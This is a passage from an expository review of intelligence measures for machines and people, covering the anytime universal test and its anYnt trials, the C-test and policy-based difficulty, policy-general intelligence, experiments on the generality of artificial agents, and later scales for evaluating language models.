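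Hibbard's contrived machine gives one favoured environment more than 99.9% of the total weight and pushes the complexity of all others above 11. In the anytime test, that environment would come up only once. The examiner would then find no environments at the next few levels, raise the complexity until the others appeared, and continue as usual. In a test of 49 environments, the favoured one would determine a forty-ninth of the score instead of practically all of it.

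Adaptive selection does not help against Leike and Hutter's machine, on which every program begins with m extra bits that specify the steps at which to swap the agent's two actions. All swap patterns are equally complex on this machine, so they appear at the same level. Swapping actions also does not affect balance or reward sensitivity. If the slots allow no more than m actions, all agents again have practically the same expected reward. The test therefore still needs a reasonable reference machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept this and write that bias can enter only through the choice of machine and the limits on testing time.

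### Trials with people and a learning program

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and three colleagues built prototypes of the test in a project called anYnt. According to its project page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the project ran from September 2009 to December 2011 with funding from the Spanish education and science ministry.

Each environment in the prototype was a small network of cells. Two figures called Good and Evil moved around it, both repeating the same sequence of moves. The agent earned a positive reward when it landed on Good's cell and a negative one on Evil's. It could see the whole network, but it had to find out which figure was which and guess where Good would go next. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that they avoided an ordinary grid because people and many animals have an inborn sense of direction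 that would give them an advantage.

The program in the trials was Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates it after every step. Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), compared it with three simple agents over 10,000 steps in a network of eight cells. An agent that moved at random averaged about 0, and one that went after Good whenever it was within reach averaged about 0.5. Q-learning reached about 0.625, and an "oracle" that was given the next moves of Good and Evil in advance reached about 0.83. Over 300 further environments, Q-learning's rewards fell as the estimated complexity rose, while the other agents' rewards hardly changed. This suggests that the complexity estimate tracked difficulty for an agent that had to learn.

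Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) next compared people with Q-learning in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. They recruited 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers, aged 20 to 50, from a university department. Each person took one test of seven environments, which grew from three cells to nine and from 20 steps to 80. A test had 350 steps in total and was designed to last about 20 minutes. The team ran Q-learning on the same 20 tests. To avoid giving people hints, the test interface used neutral symbols, with no skull for Evil, for example.

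Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Both did worse in more complex environments, and the correlation between complexity and reward was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for the people (−0.26).

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the result as a sign that the test was not general enough, though they said they could not be certain. They did not conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. Some features of the trial favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, with 1,000 practice sessions each, and kept the best. The people had no practice, and in the questionnaire that Insa Cabrera reports, most said they did not understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through. Many also found the coloured cells distracting.

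The trial provides little evidence about Definition 18 itself, because the prototype left out the definition's central feature. All agents faced the same seven environment sizes regardless of their results, and speed did not count.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that the main problem was the distribution of environments. They argued that a universal distribution mostly produces very simple patterns and leaves no room for rich interaction. However, the prototype's distribution only roughly resembled a universal one. The prototype generated the sequence for Good and Evil one move at a time, with every action equally likely, and stopped at a random point. Short sequences were therefore more common than long ones, but among sequences of the same length, a regular one such as 121212 was no more likely than an irregular one such as 122121. Until the sequence began to repeat, earlier moves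 did not help predict later ones, as in Wolpert's even count. Spotting patterns within a sequence was therefore of little use, and the rest was simple enough for Q-learning's table to capture in part.

In 2012, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues added that the exercises were independent, so people could not build on what they had learned in earlier ones, and that Good and Evil never reacted to the agent. They judged that the test was going in the right direction but did not yet place different kinds of agents correctly on one scale. They wanted future tests to give more weight to environments where agents build up knowledge and interact with others that respond to them.

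## Weighting tasks by the difficulty of their solutions

After the trials of the anytime test, Hernández-Orallo found a different way to choose tasks in a test he had helped design more than a decade earlier.

### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test in 1998. The test-taker sees letter series like those in IQ tests and supplies the next letter. In the series a, d, g, j, each letter is three places after the previous one, so the answer is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x alternates between two simpler series. One runs backwards through the alphabet from a (a, z, y, x), and the other takes every second letter (a, c, e), so the answer is g.

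The difficulty of a series, written h, is its Kt, the complexity measure that includes running time. The first series has a difficulty of 9 and the second 12. At each difficulty, the examiner picks the same number of series at random and records the share the test-taker gets right. The score is the sum of these shares, weighted either equally or more heavily at harder levels. The test thus uses complexity to sort the tasks, without giving simpler ones more weight.

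People got fewer series right as h rose from 7 to 14, and Hernández-Orallo reports that their results also correlated with their IQ scores. This is good evidence for the scale, because the designers calculated h without looking at anyone's answers. But calculating h takes a lot of computation. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) quotes a critique according to which finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo replies that a good test is worth the effort, since the designer calculates the difficulties only once.

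The C-test is also narrow. Bayesian Investor's *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), a review of the book, reports that Hernández-Orallo does not think the C-test measures intelligence, because a 960-line program matches people on this kind of test.

### From series to environments

In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo disputes some researchers' view that Legg and Hutter's measure is the extension of the C-test to interactive tasks. In the C-test, the test-taker has to find the program that generates a letter series, so the task and its solution are equally complex. In an interactive environment, their complexity can differ widely. For example, an environment might show a new, irregular picture at every step and always reward pressing the left button. Its program must contain all the pictures and could be thousands of bits long, but the solution is just to press left.

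A solution is never much longer than its environment, because a policy can include a copy of the environment and use it to work out which actions are rewarded. This holds even for the needle functions, where a policy that goes straight to the needle only has to contain the needle's position, although finding that policy is hard.

Hernández-Orallo therefore defines the difficulty of a task as the length of its shortest acceptable policy. With results scaled from 0 to 1, a policy is acceptable if its expected result is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance set by the tester:

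$$\hbar^{[\epsilon]}(\mu) = \min\{\,L(\pi) : \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)] \ge 1-\epsilon\,\}.$$

Here L(π) is the length of policy π in bits and R(π, μ) is its result on task μ. An environment that rewards everything has the lowest difficulty, and one that never rewards anything has infinite difficulty. The definition therefore excludes many of the useless environments for which the anytime test needed separate rules.

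Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, analysed environments by the complexity of the policies that do well in them. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Stochastic Tasks*, instead defines difficulty by effort, as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find and verify an acceptable policy. The two measures are related because a search that tries programs in order of length goes through about $2^L$ of them to reach one of length L, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is L. Running and checking the programs adds further steps.

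### Why the score stays finite

An agent response curve shows, for each difficulty, the share of tasks on which the agent is acceptable. Under the definition by length, the area beneath it is always finite:

1. If an agent of length L is acceptable on a task, the task's shortest acceptable policy has at most L bits, so its difficulty is at most L.
2. The agent is therefore acceptable on no task harder than L. Its curve is 0 from there on, and the area is at most L.

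The tester can therefore give every difficulty the same weight. Unlike weights on environments, these weights need not shrink, because each agent's results drop to zero as difficulty rises. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 40 scores twice as high as one that solves everything up to 20.

The proof depends on the acceptance threshold. Without it, a very simple agent could collect small rewards on tasks of every difficulty, and its total could grow without limit. The proof also fails if difficulty includes running time, because a short program that runs for a very long time may solve tasks of any difficulty. The tester then needs to set a time limit or a maximum difficulty. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a maximum of 200 bits would be ample, since searching through policies of that length without prior knowledge is extremely hard.

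### Three ways to weight tasks

*C-tests revisited* compares three ways of combining results:

| Where the examiner starts | How the examiner gets to a task |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Weight each task by $2^{-K}$, as Legg and Hutter do |
| Difficulties | Weight difficulties equally, then weight the tasks at each difficulty by $2^{-K}$ |
| Difficulties, then solutions | Weight difficulties equally, then all policies of that length equally, then the tasks each policy solves by $2^{-K}$ |

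Tasks of the same difficulty cannot all have equal weight, because there may be infinitely many of them. For instance, pressing left solves every environment that rewards the left button, whatever pictures it shows. But there are only finitely many policies of a given length, so they can all have equal weight.

The extra step of weighting solutions before tasks preserves the variety of solutions tested. Suppose that at one difficulty, ten tasks reward pressing left and one rewards pressing whichever button is lit, and that all eleven are equally complex. An agent that only presses left scores 10/11 if the examiner skips this step and weights the tasks directly. If the examiner first gives the two solutions equal weight, the same agent scores 1/2.

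In full, the version that starts from difficulties and then solutions is

$$\Psi(\pi)=\sum_{h} \frac{w(h)}{N(h)} \sum_{\pi':\,L(\pi')=h} \frac{1}{\nu(\pi')} \sum_{\mu\,:\,\pi' \text{ acceptable}} 2^{-K(\mu)} A(\pi,\mu),$$

where w(h) is the weight of difficulty h, N(h) is the number of policies of that length, and ν(π′) makes the weights of the tasks for π′ add up to 1. A(π, μ) is 1 if the agent is acceptable on the task and 0 otherwise.

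The formula's innermost sum should include only tasks for which π′ is a shortest acceptable policy. As written, it includes every task that π′ solves, even if a shorter policy also solves it. An environment that rewards everything would therefore be counted at every difficulty, with a large weight because its program is short. Every agent would pass it each time, so with equal weights on all difficulties the total would be infinite.

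In 2014, Hernández-Orallo found it simpler and more natural to go straight from difficulties to tasks. He thought a step in between was worthwhile only if it made a test easier to construct. He later changed his mind.

### Policy-general intelligence

"General Intelligence", chapter 11 of Hernández-Orallo's book (2017), starts with the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull, who wanted a single art that would solve every solvable problem. In modern terms, the question is whether one policy could be acceptable on all solvable tasks. The proof above rules this out for any agent of finite length if there are solvable tasks of every difficulty. Such tasks are easy to construct, for example by rewarding only one long, irregular sequence of button presses.

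The chapter explores two routes to a most general ability, considering all possible tasks and looking for a universal g factor, a component common to all abilities. The section headings on the first route go from "Task Diversity from a Universal Distribution?" to "Ensuring Diversity: Considering All Policies". In 2019, Hernández-Orallo called the resulting measure policy-general intelligence and described it as "one particular way of reconciling different views of generality".

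The no-free-lunch theorems require an even weighting of outputs, or at least block uniformity for search. Policy-general intelligence doesn't meet this condition, because it weights solutions evenly only when they are the same size. If all difficulties count equally, a short solution gets far more weight than a long one, because the number of programs roughly doubles with each extra bit. A 10-bit solution gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. The result is close to a universal distribution over solutions. It still favors simplicity, but now in solutions, where Hibbard thought Occam's razor belonged.

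The change also defeats Leike and Hutter's action-swapping machine. Regular patterns of swaps have short solutions and irregular ones usually have long solutions, so their difficulties differ. Irregular patterns therefore no longer outweigh regular ones, even though they are far more numerous. This works only if the tester measures the length of solutions in an ordinary language, not one contrived like Leike and Hutter's machine.

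Agents can still get equal scores at a single difficulty, for the same reason as in the two-button environments with evenly weighted lists. So dropping the theorems' premise doesn't guarantee that agents will score differently on every set of tasks.

The choice of reference machine matters less than before. If two machines differ by at most 11 bits, a task's difficulty changes by at most 11 levels, while its weight under $2^{-K}$ could change by a large factor. Hernández-Orallo therefore calls the approach "less subjective" in his 2018 slides, *Diversity Unites In Intelligence*. The choice of machine still determines which tasks dominate within a level or represent a given solution.

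The acceptance threshold is another choice. Hernández-Orallo considers its exact value unimportant because every environment has a counterpart with the same structure but rescaled rewards. This is reasonable for the set of all tasks but not for a finite test, where an agent that scores 0.85 on every task passes them all at a threshold of 0.8 and none at 0.9.

### Taking the weights from the world

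One could instead let the world determine the weights. Hernández-Orallo's book discusses a Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. In his endorsement of the book, Dowe explains the idea as judging things in an environment where they have evolved to survive. The 2018 slides describe a purely cognitive evolution in which all agents have the same body, and say that the presence of other agents completely changes the distribution of tasks.

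This would meet Wolpert's demand for a structure in the world that favours a method. But the weights would then depend on one evolutionary history and on which other agents happened to be around, which is a serious drawback for comparing minds with different histories.

The AI researcher François Chollet limits the range of tasks to human concerns in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He interprets the no-free-lunch theorem as showing that an algorithm must suit its problems to do better than chance. He adds that "every possible problem" in the theorem means a uniform distribution over problems, which does not describe the problems that matter in our universe. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the range of tasks. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, assumes prior knowledge as close as possible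 to what people are born with.

Chollet and Hernández-Orallo thus agree about what is wrong with the uniform average but disagree about how wide a range of tasks a test should cover. A human-centred range makes it easier to choose tasks and interpret scores, but the results reveal little about an animal or program whose abilities lie outside that range.

### Whether artificial agents show generality

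Even if some agents can in theory be better than others in general, real agents may all be specialists. The 2019 paper examines this using an idea from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He also found that this link was weaker among people with higher ability: the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a group of normal ability.

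Hernández-Orallo first analysed 23 programs from a 2015 video-game competition in which they had to play 49 games they had not seen before. He treated each game's five levels as separate tasks. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106. He concluded that even the best programs were not really general game players.

The second experiment used a ring of 21 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. A fixed rule updates every cell according to its own content and that of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and each served as a task. The agent sits on one cell, sees the two cells beside it, and can move or change its own cell. It earns more reward when there are more 1s nearby. Over 400 randomly generated programs, the average correlation was 0.125, partly because a program that keeps writing 1s does well under many rules.

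To remove this advantage, Hernández-Orallo reversed the goal in half of the tasks, so that the agent had to surround itself with 0s. He noted that all agents would then score the same on average, "a kind of no-free lunch result". An agent that cannot see its rewards behaves the same way under both goals, so its gains under one cancel its losses under the other. To let average scores differ, he showed agents whether their last reward was above 0.25. The average correlation, now over 256 programs, fell to 0.004.

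He then checked whether correlations weakened among more capable agents, as Spearman had found in people. Correlations did not clearly decline in the video games. In the first version of the cell experiment, they fell slightly with ability, but so did the variation between agents, which could explain the drop. After he reversed half of the goals and gave more capable agents harder tasks, correlations rose very slightly with ability. For this comparison, he estimated each task's difficulty from the shortest successful policy among 400 random ones.

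These results do not support Spearman's law for artificial agents, but they are only weak evidence against it. A correlation of 0.004 can hardly get weaker, and Hernández-Orallo describes most of the random programs as clueless. He suggests, as a hypothesis for further experiments, that generality might increase with ability.

### Later measures

Correlations describe a group of agents, so they cannot show how general any one agent is. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues published a measure of generality for individual agents, which he had already presented in the 2018 slides. An agent's capability, Ψ, is the area under its response curve. Its spread is $\sqrt{\Psi(2H-\Psi)}$, where H is the average difficulty of its successes, with every level counting equally. Its generality is 1 divided by the spread. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing above has Ψ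 = 10, H = 5 and a spread of 0, so it is perfectly general. An agent that solves half of the tasks at every level up to 20 also has Ψ = 10, but its H and spread are both 10.

In C-test results from 48 people, more capable people tended to be more general by this measure, with a correlation of 0.36 on a normalised scale. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and failed on easy ones with a different pattern.

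*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Hernández-Orallo, replaces the single difficulty with 18 scales for testing language models. The scales cover reasoning, knowledge and other demands, and run from 0 to 5 or more. A language model rates each question using written descriptions of the levels. For example, a question with ten easy sums scores higher on volume than one with a single sum, but no higher on quantitative reasoning. The team applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks and estimated the abilities of 15 models from how their success changed as the demands rose. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, one would predict failure because the demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability.

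Neither the 2021 measure nor these scales use a universal distribution over tasks. The 2021 measure takes whatever tasks and difficulty scale the tester supplies. It is linked to program length only through scales that are based on program length, such as that of the C-test. Zhou and colleagues take their questions from benchmarks and base their scales largely on research into human, animal and artificial abilities. In the supplement to their 2026 *Nature* paper, they write that the resulting abilities rank models "independently of the distribution of instances that composes the benchmark". The scales reduce the influence of how often each kind of question appears, but the results depend on which abilities the researchers chose to distinguish and how they described the levels. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which extends this line of work to models' propensities, uses the same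 18 scales.
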